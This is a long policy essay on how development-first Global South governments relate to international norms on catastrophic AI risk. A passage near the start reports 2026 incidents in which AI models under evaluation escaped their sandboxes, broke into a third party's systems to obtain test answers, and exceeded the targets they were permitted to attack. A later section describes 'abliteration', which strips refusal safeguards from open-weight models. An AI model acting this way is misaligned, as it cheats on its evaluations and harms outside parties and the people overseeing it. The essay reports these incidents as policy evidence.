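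*The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site before the summit, makes a more moderate case. It supports continued research on frontier risks but argues that talk of existential risk overshadows AI's energy use, job losses, misinformation and digital exclusion. It argues that the urgent question for most people is whether the systems they encounter today are reliable, safe and useful.

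Events in 2026 tested the claim that these dangers are speculative, above all the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI had been evaluating how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. The disclosure prompted new calls to restrict the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

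OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says one of its teams had already noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company did not yet understand what it implied. OpenAI fixed part of the problem in early July and resumed the tests. It now calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

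Anthropic then found three break-ins in its own security tests. They involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The true rate is probably higher, because the first search missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026.

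When Singh said in February that the worst had not come true, an Anthropic model had already broken into a real third party's systems, and the company would not find out for about another six months. He was still right that the worst had not happened, but the lack of known incidents was not reassuring, because nobody had been looking closely for them.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute, an outside body, found a milder version of the same behaviour and told OpenAI about it. During a routine test on simulated networks, models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted targets. The institute identified 19 cases, two involving an OpenAI model. No real organisation was at risk.

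The July incident was only partly a loss of control. The models pursued goals their makers had not intended, but staff at both companies could still stop them and did so once they noticed. The models were trying to cheat on a test, not to gain power for its own sake, and the incident provides no evidence about whether AI can help someone make a biological weapon.

The incidents therefore show that models can escape their limits in practice, but they do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers similarly wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". MK, the Pioneer columnist who wanted India to support a pause, accepted that there was room to doubt predictions of human extinction, but still thought it wrong to wait for the worst case while failures kept happening.

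An Indian or Kenyan official could reply that when one technology company's models break into another's systems, the two companies and their own regulators should deal with it. That argument is weaker if such abilities spread beyond a few American companies, as OpenAI expects. Fortune suggests that a bank or a hospital could be the next victim, and the countries with the fewest security teams would probably take longest to recover.

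### Rules written elsewhere

According to the argument from exclusion, a rule binds a country only if that country had a fair chance to shape it. A few governments and companies shaped the norms on frontier risk, and 118 UN members took no part in any of the main initiatives. By this argument, those countries have no duty to follow the resulting rules.

BRICS leaders expressed this concern in Rio when they warned of a "legitimacy gap", and Kenya's digital minister came close to expressing it in Geneva. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, described an unintended exclusion in Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026). She said the people with the time and resources to attend have dominated past standard-setting, which has tended to leave out experts from the Global South.

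The obvious objection is that AI can harm a country or company that had no part in writing the rules. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its models, but those models still attacked it. An epidemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would spread through countries that were not invited to the Bletchley summit. Whether a model can help make that pathogen is also a question of fact, and the answer does not vary by country.

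This gives Zambia a reason to want good rules, but not necessarily the existing ones. Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk to tolerate, for what benefit, and whom to warn when a model crosses it. A government could accept every test result and still want a say in those decisions.

Exclusion can also make the rules worse. Iluobe and Selvan cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure, state capacity and languages differ. They fear "governance dependency", in which rules made abroad govern African AI systems without reflecting African priorities.

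The argument that these countries were left out is weaker for some of those that use it. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul ministerial statement, so they cannot say that nobody consulted them about severe risks. They can still object that companies set the risk thresholds without them.

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that even a country that was left out may do better by joining than by refusing, because institutions and standards are hard to change once they are in place. A second precedent that Abungu and colleagues discuss, the dispute over drug patents, supports this conclusion. Developing countries argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed in Doha that its patent rules should not stop governments from protecting health. The developing countries won this agreement by bargaining inside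 the organisation.

### Chips, models and markets

Of these governments' fears, lock-in has the most recent evidence behind it. A country that wants to catch up in AI needs advanced chips, access to good models, and markets where its own companies can sell. A few states and companies control much of this and can withhold it in the name of safety while keeping it for themselves. On this view, if they do, safety rules will make a temporary lead permanent, so latecomers should resist such rules.

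The BRICS leaders had this worry in mind when they asked for easier access to AI's "critical components", as did MK when he warned that a pause could freeze the existing hierarchy. S. Krishnan, India's top IT official, had the same worry after the American export order of June 2026.

The argument conflates measures that restrict what other countries can obtain with very different ones that put duties on the companies building the most capable models.

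| Measure | Who bears the direct cost | Effect on a country that is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Buyers abroad | Less computing power of its own |
| Limits on who may use a model | Users abroad | Sudden loss of tools it may rely on |
| Limits on open-weight releases | Developers, and everyone who builds on their models | Loss of a cheap way to build its own systems |
| Costly licences for all developers | Small companies most of all | Fewer domestic developers |
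| Tests and thresholds for the most capable models | Frontier developers | Little at first, apart from later releases |
| Reports of serious incidents | Developers whose models cause them | Earlier warning, if governments share the reports |

The lock-in argument is strong against the June export order and costly licences but weak against the Seoul commitments. No Indian or African developer had to sign those commitments, and they apply to models well beyond what these developers can build. A government could reasonably oppose every measure in the first four rows and support the last two.

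However, the two groups can overlap. A capability threshold stays fixed while developers improve, so if OpenAI is right that others will soon match its models, a rule that affects five companies today might affect an Indian start-up in two years. The start-up would then have duties that the leaders did not have when they reached the same level. That is hard on the start-up, but its model would be just as dangerous as theirs had been. Governments could reduce the burden by sharing tests and safeguards, so that latecomers spend less on compliance than the leaders did.

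A duty on frontier developers can also restrict access to their models. If a company considers a model too risky for general release and gives it only to selected customers, those customers gain an advantage that nobody would have if the company withheld the model from everyone.

After the Hugging Face incident, the company began reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models. OpenAI then admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to OpenAI's cyber tools. A hospital in Pune or an electricity company in Lagos might need the same help, and a list of trusted users made up mostly of American firms would leave both less protected. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". This is a safety argument for access that development-first governments have hardly used, although it is incomplete because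 attackers can download open models too.

### Racing while urging caution

The last argument is that the people warning of catastrophic risk may not be sincere. If they believed their own warnings, they would slow down, and they have not slowed down much. Either they do not believe the warnings or they expect others to make the sacrifice, and in both cases poorer countries have no reason to act on their advice.

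Ministers rarely say this in formal speeches, perhaps because they hope for investment from the same companies, but campaigners and columnists are more direct. "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," Adams said in New Delhi, and asked whose idea of the pace everyone was listening to. MK noted that the September call for a slowdown came from "the people running the race".

A warning can be true even if the person giving it ignores it. Racing is also weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that stopped alone would lose its place to a competitor without making the world much safer. Dario Amodei could believe his own appeal and still think that Anthropic must keep up. In that case the problem is coordination, and the usual remedy is a rule that applies to all competitors. The inconsistency between racing and warning of danger is therefore a better argument for binding rules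 than for ignoring the warnings.

The argument also tends to treat people who disagree as one group. The governments that called for control of frontier models in the autumn of 2026, led by Finland and Norway, are not the ones leading the AI race. The American government is leading it but has not been urging caution, as Michael Kratsios made plain in New Delhi. The charge of inconsistency fits the American companies best, and China to some extent.

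Restraint by one country achieves little if others can ignore it, so a government may reasonably make its restraint conditional on theirs and ask for outside checks. But the same standard applies to India. It planned with other governments in Seoul to identify thresholds for severe risks, and MK complained that India had never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow down.

### Public hopes and worries

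Governments that put development first often seem to assume that their people are keen on AI. The best evidence on whether they are comes from the Pew Research Center report *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). It draws on nationally representative surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and of 5,023 Americans in June. Interviewers surveyed people in person in India, Brazil and the three African countries.

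The main question was how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel.

| Country | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally both | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
| South Africa | 18% | 30% | 42% | 10% | 34% |
| Kenya | 17% | 31% | 43% | 10% | 49% |
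| Brazil | 10% | 48% | 37% | 5% | 30% |
| Germany | 17% | 29% | 53% | 1% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 13% | 39% | 46% | 2% | 10% |
| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% | 5% |

Indians and Nigerians were much less worried about AI than Americans, but not much more excited. In India, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited, though only narrowly in India. Kenyans and South Africans answered much as Germans did, and Brazilians were about as worried as Americans. Much of India's apparent calm comes from people who gave no answer, many of whom had probably not heard enough about AI to have an opinion.

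Surveys that recruit people online produce much more positive results. Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) is based on an online survey of 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April 2026, including about 1,000 in India. In the Indian sample, 79% said AI made them excited, 63% said it made them nervous, and nearly 80% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products.

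The difference is partly due to wording, since Pew made people weigh excitement against concern, while Ipsos let them report both, and many did. The larger part is probably due to who answered. In the Ipsos sample, 82% said they understood what AI is, while only 46% of Indians in Pew's sample had heard even a little about it. The year between the surveys is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Ipsos (2026) describes its Indian respondents as "affluent online consumers", and the head of its Indian business acknowledged that they represent a richer and more urban group.

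Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* finds that in many countries, people who are online less often are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and people who have heard a lot about it are more likely to be mainly excited. An online sample therefore makes a country look more enthusiastic than it is. The effect should be larger in India than in Germany, where nearly everyone is online, so online surveys also exaggerate the gap in enthusiasm between poor and rich countries.

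This affects other well-known results. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies, including India, Nigeria and Egypt, trust AI more and are more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. But those controls would not correct for a sample that missed people who are offline, because an educated young Nigerian who answers online surveys may differ from one who is rarely online.

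Some of the optimism appears to be real. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada were the most negative. Brazil's high ranking is surprising given Pew's result. People may worry about AI in their daily lives and still expect their country to gain from it, and the two polls may also have sampled different groups of Brazilians.

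Young people in poorer countries also have high hopes for AI. In a 2026 survey by the charity Restless Development and academics at Makerere and Cambridge universities, nearly 80% of 1,864 adults aged 18 to 35 expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff, a South African technology site.

People can be hopeful about AI and still fear it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the global share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who felt nervous rose to 52%. In the Public First poll, the most common fears included loss of human control over advanced AI, job losses and misuse. That result combines all 15 countries, so it does not show that Nigerians or Indians fear losing control as much as Canadians do.

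Pew also asked whom people trust to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% trusted their own country, the highest share among the 25 countries surveyed, compared with 64% who trusted the United States and 27% who trusted China. This fits the Indian government's wish to write its own rules. In Nigeria, only 46% trusted their own country, while 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China. Kenyans also trusted both powers more than their own country. Many respondents knew little about AI and were probably expressing a general view of each government. Even so, the objection to foreign rules seems to come more from African officials than from the African public.

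None of these surveys asked people to choose between faster development and stronger protection against catastrophe, so no government can claim that its public has endorsed its order of priorities. In the Ipsos survey, 83% of the Indian sample thought companies should have to disclose when their products use AI, which suggests that even enthusiasts want some rules. Gallup may provide better data. In late 2025 it tested questions in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain for a survey meant to work across very different populations. It expects to find many people who have heard of AI but never used it, a group that online surveys easily miss.

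### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the cost

A government may hesitate over frontier-risk rules because it doubts the danger, or because it accepts the danger but objects to bearing the burden of the rules. One way to tell is to ask whether it would support a rule if others bore the burden and its own access to AI were secure.

Barbados and Eswatini evidently take the danger seriously, since both asked for stronger rules than any summit had produced. Kenya probably does too. The Indian officials who saw no reason to pause in September said they were concerned about safety and were defending India's own research, which suggests that they worried mainly about what a pause would do to that research. Singh's remark in February was closer to doubt about the danger, and so was Kratsios's dismissal of "speculative risks", although the US government also has a lead in AI to protect. Most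 African AI strategies do not discuss the danger in enough detail to show what their governments think of it.

New evidence can change a government's view of the danger, as the incidents of 2026 seem to have done in Delhi, where ministers began planning an AI law. But a log of every escaped model would not settle who will pay for Kenya's testers or whether India's hospitals will keep their software. Stronger evidence could even worsen the dispute over who bears the burden, because the more alarming the models become, the more tempted their home governments will be to keep them from everyone else.

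## Whether a third pole weakens or broadens agreement on catastrophic risk

A third pole would be a group of states that shapes AI rules independently of China and of the United States and its allies. Governments that put development first might form one, with India as a would-be leader. People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether to welcome it. A wider agenda could weaken the existing norm by making risk commitments vaguer or fewer, but it could also broaden the norm by leading more states to adopt it.

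Agreement can shrink in one respect while it grows in another, so it helps to measure separately how many states join a text, how specific its duties are, and which catastrophic harms it covers.

| Text | States that joined | Most specific duty on severe risk | Catastrophic harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Developers should test their models | Biological misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control |
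| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Governments to propose shared thresholds by the next summit | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 and two commissions | None | None |
| BRICS texts, July 2025 and September 2026 | 10 or 11 | None | Computer attacks (2025) |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90, the EU and a UN agency | None | None |
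| Geneva co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | None (163 delegations attended) | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission, rising to 32 | Companies to test before release and admit independent evaluators | Models that get around test safeguards and break into real systems |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | Developers to keep the means to shut their models down | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

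The text with the most signers has the fewest duties, and the Paris Call covers the most harms but has few signers. BRICS and the Call for Control don't fit this pattern. BRICS agreed to no duties on severe risk even though it has only ten or eleven members, and the Call for Control gained twelve states in two months despite its firm demands.

### Who signed the two calls of autumn 2026

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, with many leaders joining by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states,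 with the addition of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. One company, Sakana AI of Tokyo, was missing from the later list for no stated reason.

Sierra Leone is clearly part of the Global South and one of the world's poorest countries. Bahrain belongs to the Group of 77 but is a rich Gulf monarchy. India, Brazil and Kenya are on neither list.

Developers who signed the Paris Call agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate". They also agreed to keep fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, but did not agree on a level of risk that would require their use. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

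The Call for Control, which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, attracted more Global South countries. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the number at 21 by the next day. India, Brazil, China and the United States were not among the first signers.

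The signers wanted mandatory testing before release. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They wanted both done "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI." South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, signed nine days after BRICS issued a declaration with no such demands.

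### The case for dilution

The argument that a wider agenda weakens the norm rests on three premises:

- agendas are finite, so every new subject takes time from catastrophic risk;
- a text that needs everyone's consent will be as vague as its least willing signer wants;
- vague texts take pressure off developers.

Adding development topics to the agenda does leave less time for catastrophic risk at a single meeting. Only one of the seven New Delhi working groups was about safety, and when ministers spend an afternoon on reskilling, they have less time to discuss bioweapons. But governments can hold more meetings, as they did in the autumn of 2026. Some additions also take up little space in an agreement. The Call for Control addresses access in one clause of one sentence and part of one demand.

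If each government has a strictest text it would accept, a declaration that everyone must sign can be no stricter than the lowest of these limits. Adding a government can therefore weaken the declaration but never strengthen it. The early summits fit this pattern. At Bletchley, a group that included China and Brazil encouraged testing, while ministers at Seoul, without either country, planned shared thresholds.

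However, the government willing to accept the least in New Delhi was probably that of the United States, which rejected global governance of AI outright. If so, the sixty or so additional governments did not weaken the text, because it was already as weak as the United States required. The US position had also changed before India's summit. According to Brookings, JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris a year earlier, and the US government renamed its safety institute that June.

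The United States cannot fully explain why the Paris statement and the BRICS texts leave out biological weapons, since it did not sign the former and had no part in the latter. The omission is the best evidence that development-first governments weaken the norm, but it shows only that no government insisted on the subject strongly enough, not that every government would have refused it. South Africa and the Emirates readily signed a stricter text when Finland and Norway offered one.

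The Call for Control may offer a way around the consensus problem. The governments behind it wrote down what they wanted and left it open for others to join, so reluctant states could stay out without weakening the text. The drawback is that the most important states may stay out, as the United States and China did.

The claim about pressure on developers is the weakest of the three, because much of that pressure comes from domestic law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither law depends on what 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi. Even the US government, as Brookings notes, told federal agencies in April 2025 to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", two months after refusing to sign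 in Paris.

Developers' promises also grew stronger after the New Delhi summit. Several developers accepted independent audits in September 2026, and three of them signed the Paris Call in November. Break-ins by their own models are a much more likely reason for these stronger promises than any summit text.

One episode supports the claim. Ministers at Seoul planned to produce shared thresholds, but these disappeared from the agenda in Paris. At a narrower summit, ministers might have been too embarrassed to produce nothing. But Paris had two hosts, France and India, and the American government had just changed, so it is hard to know how much the wider agenda was to blame.

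### The case for broadening

The opposing argument is that a norm on catastrophic risk needs wide support because dangerous models could be trained or misused anywhere. If only a few countries follow the rules, the dangerous work can move to the others. Abungu and colleagues open their 2023 paper with a warning by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that global AI governance is only as good as "the worst governed country, company, or technology". States are also more likely to uphold a norm they helped to write.

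Whether the weakest-link argument is right depends on the harm. Only a few companies in a few countries can currently train a frontier model, so rules in those countries would cover most of the danger from training. The argument applies much better to models that people can download anywhere.

Abungu and colleagues made four claims about why the Global South matters, of which three are technical. They have aged very differently.

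The paper claimed in part that India and others might train highly capable AI on their own supercomputers. India's best, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world in 2023. That claim now looks weak, because leading developers use clusters of 100,000 chips or more for one model, while India's entire subsidised pool has about 38,000 chips for all users. The paper also assumed that the United States was unlikely to deny India the best chips. Little more than a year later, a US rule, since repealed, put India in a second tier of buyers.

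The part about rented data centres has held up better. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for over a gigawatt of capacity in India within ten years, and a foreign company could train a frontier model on that. The paper also cited an estimate that between 325 and 1,400 data centres worldwide were large enough to host an AI supercomputer, which is obsolete because it assumed 10 megawatts would be enough and the largest training sites now use many times more. Abungu and colleagues wanted host governments to inspect data centres at random and heavily penalise operators who fail to report large training runs.

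Many of the people who rated models' answers for developers worked in poorer countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm working for OpenAI, reportedly paid Kenyan workers $13 to $16 a day. The paper argued that such countries could gain influence over AI development because these ratings were important. This claim has probably held up worst, because developers now rely much more on feedback from other models and on tasks that a computer can mark, a possibility raised in the paper. Even in 2023, a company that disliked Kenya's rules could have moved the work elsewhere.

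The paper's other technical claim was that people in countries such as India could turn openly released models into more dangerous ones. This claim has become more important since then.

### The hazards of open-weight models

In 2023 the main worry was that developers would imitate much larger models by further training small open models on their answers. This had come to require little computing power because new methods adjusted only a small number of added parameters. Abungu and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting models often copied the larger model's confident style better than its knowledge. Few people need to imitate larger models now, because companies, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of very capable models.

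Open-weight models pose three risks that models running on their developer's own servers largely avoid. Users can remove the safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern that makes a model refuse and deletes it. The developer cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy, so it cannot ban someone who asks about pathogens. It also cannot recall the model if someone discovers a danger later. Testing before release therefore has to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

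Open-weight models appeal to development-first governments because nobody abroad can withdraw a downloaded copy. That same feature means a dangerous model can't be recalled, so the catastrophic-risk norm and the wish for AI sovereignty conflict more directly over open weights than over any other issue.

The Paris Call leaves the conflict unresolved. Developers "acknowledge" both the risk of people removing safeguards and the importance of preserving the benefits of open weights. The signers include Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, but no Chinese developer.

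Abungu and colleagues proposed that anyone who alters the most advanced open models should assess the risks, disclose them to a government agency and, if the risk is severe, get official approval before release. This could work for universities and companies, but it would not stop a terrorist, who has no reason to comply. It would also put most of the paperwork on the start-ups that India and Kenya want to encourage. Harm is most effectively prevented at the original release, which leaves the problem with a few companies and their governments. Wide support matters more after release, when police and hospitals in every country may have to deal with the consequences.

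### How developing countries changed other rules

Abungu and colleagues argue that developing countries have repeatedly changed international rules by adopting a shared narrative, and give climate change and drug patents as their main examples.

At the time of the Paris climate talks in 2015, India was the world's third-largest carbon emitter and still relied on coal to reduce poverty. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that climate justice required leaving developing countries room to grow and rich countries making the deepest cuts. The final agreement says that developed countries "should" lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies, and only encourages developing countries to move towards economy-wide targets.

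The patent dispute began with a 1994 trade agreement that required countries to protect patents on medicines for at least 20 years. As HIV spread, South Africa led the campaign that ended in the Doha agreement of 2001, which confirmed that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without its owner's consent. That did not help countries with no drug industry, so in 2003 World Trade Organization members agreed to let those countries import such copies.

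These precedents show that developing countries can change rules, but in both cases they won looser duties. That was the right outcome for HIV drugs. For climate, it was fair but allowed more warming, because a tonne of carbon has the same effect whether it is emitted in India or America. A looser duty on AI would add little risk while a country has no frontier developers, but more if it acquires them.

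Abungu and colleagues warned that if Global South countries come to believe highly capable AI is crucial for development, they may back weaker international rules and relax their own data and labour laws to attract companies. Much of the New Delhi summit reflected something close to that belief. Their paper is therefore evidence that the Global South has influence, which it could use to weaken the norm on catastrophic risk as easily as to broaden it. The paper recommended involving these countries early, because governments that have to fight for a voice will be suspicious of whatever others propose.

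### Signing and adopting

A further objection to the broadening argument is that a state can sign a weak text without adopting the norm. India signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but its domestic guidelines a year and a half later contained no thresholds. Nigeria and Rwanda also signed, with little visible effect on their policies. Counting such signatures as support would greatly exaggerate the norm's reach.

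A better sign of adoption is that a government does something it would not otherwise have done and accepts some burden in doing so. Kenya meets this standard. It signed at Bletchley and Seoul, committed staff time to joint testing, and then signed the Call for Control. India partly meets it without a written text, since its officials treat the duty to report cyber incidents as covering AI agents that act beyond their instructions.

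Kenya's record fits the idea that states uphold rules they have a stake in, but Kenya may have joined early because it already cared about the issue. The other signers don't settle the question. Of the seven African and Asian countries among the first to back the Call for Control, four had been at Bletchley, but South Africa, Kazakhstan and Bahrain had not, so early inclusion was evidently not necessary for a country to sign.

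The Paris Call offers an easy route to real adoption of safety standards. Its signers promise strict compliance with those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Sierra Leone could hardly write its own standards for frontier models, but it could recognise British or European ones by law. It would then depend on rules made elsewhere, which many African critics object to.

### Trading safety for access

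If poorer countries want access and others want support for safety rules, the two sides could trade. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led World Internet Conference report with a co-leader from Cambridge, argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and have left countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. Its contributors include Chinese companies that would benefit from an end to the controls, but the point about willingness is consistent with India's reaction to the June 2026 cutoff.

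The best-known treaty of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate disarmament. India refused to join because the treaty made an existing inequality permanent, and it tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their export ban, although it still had not joined the treaty.

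Abungu and colleagues credit the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, with making the treaty considerably more democratic at its review conferences. That seems to overstate the change, because the same five states still have their special status.

India has long objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets the recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. A universal cap on computing power would similarly restrict countries that are behind in AI while letting the leaders keep what they have. The same objection would not apply to capability thresholds, unless the leaders exempted models they had already released.

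The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but India and China stayed out because the substitutes were expensive. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund through which rich countries would pay the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries another reason to join.

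An AI fund on this model would be small because it would pay only the extra cost of compliance, which in poor countries means some evaluators, data-centre inspectors and incident-response teams. What these governments want would cost far more. Current proposals include António Guterres's global fund, the regional computing pools discussed at Bridgetown and India's charter, which is unfunded.

None of these proposals seems to require safety duties in return. Adding them would give donors a reason to pay and recipients a reason to comply with the duties. But it would also make a cheap safety programme depend on an expensive development programme, and the safety programme might fail if the development programme did not attract donors. The Call for Control avoids this problem by asking that every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which costs much less than access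 to chips.

### A hypothetical exchange

Suppose India and Kenya made an agreement with the US government and its frontier developers.

| Party | Gives | Gets | Could cheat by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 90 days' notice before it restricts a model abroad | Inspections of data centres that use American chips | Declaring an emergency and skipping the notice |
| Frontier developers | Access for Indian and Kenyan evaluators before release, and a say in thresholds | One set of tests that both markets accept | Showing evaluators a weaker version of the model |
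| India and Kenya | Inspections, reports of large training runs, and acceptance of a delay when a model crosses a threshold | Stable access, and funding for their evaluators | Overlooking a training run by a national company or a paying tenant |

Suppose a new model crosses the agreed threshold for biological weapons, and the developer delays it in every market while improving the safeguards. An Indian hospital keeps using the previous version, which had passed its tests, so it has to wait for the improvement but loses no service. If the dangerous model is already on sale, the hospital goes back to the version before it. India would then have accepted a safety rule without the abrupt cutoff that S. Krishnan complained about.

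The agreement would be strained if American agencies or banks got the new model during the delay, perhaps to protect themselves from attacks, because India would see the delay as a safety rule that applied only to foreigners. The parties would have to agree in advance that any early access for defenders would include defenders in India and Kenya.

If Washington skipped the notice, everyone would know within hours, and India could suspend its inspections. A hidden training run is a harder violation to detect. A data centre's electricity use shows roughly how much computing is going on but not what it is for, and a developer could divide the work among several sites. Violations of the Montreal Protocol are easier to detect because scientists can measure banned chemicals in the air, while no instrument can detect AI training in a similar way. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one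 banned chemical had risen, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

For this reason the United States would probably want inspections to start before it guaranteed access, and India would want the guarantee first. They could proceed in stages, with each new data centre opening to inspectors as another batch of chips arrived. India's bargaining position would also depend on China. If Chinese developers keep publishing good open-weight models, India can get much of that access without accepting any duties, so an American offer would have to be better.

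### One bloc or several

The third pole is not a single negotiator, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. Its governments agree closely enough on access to speak together, as the Group of 77 did in Geneva, but they have no common position on catastrophic risk. Eswatini and Barbados went further than the Seoul governments, while India's officials mostly talk about the safety of users. China, if it belongs to the third pole at all, has frontier developers of its own.

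The Call for Control divided BRICS, with South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among the first to sign and India, Brazil and China absent. Several of its backers are better described as middle powers, states with real diplomatic or economic weight but no leading frontier developer. Canada and South Africa have little in common in AI policy except that, like India, they could be harmed by frontier models and cannot control them alone.

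A divided group is less able than a united one to block a strict norm, since governments that want the norm can join without waiting for the others. It is also less able to bargain. Kenya alone can offer the United States very little in exchange for guaranteed access, whereas India has a market and data centres that American companies want. If India stays out of agreements on catastrophic risk, the countries that join lose the partner with the most to offer. The Call for Control was open to leaders of other countries when it appeared, and its wording on access is close to what India already asks for.
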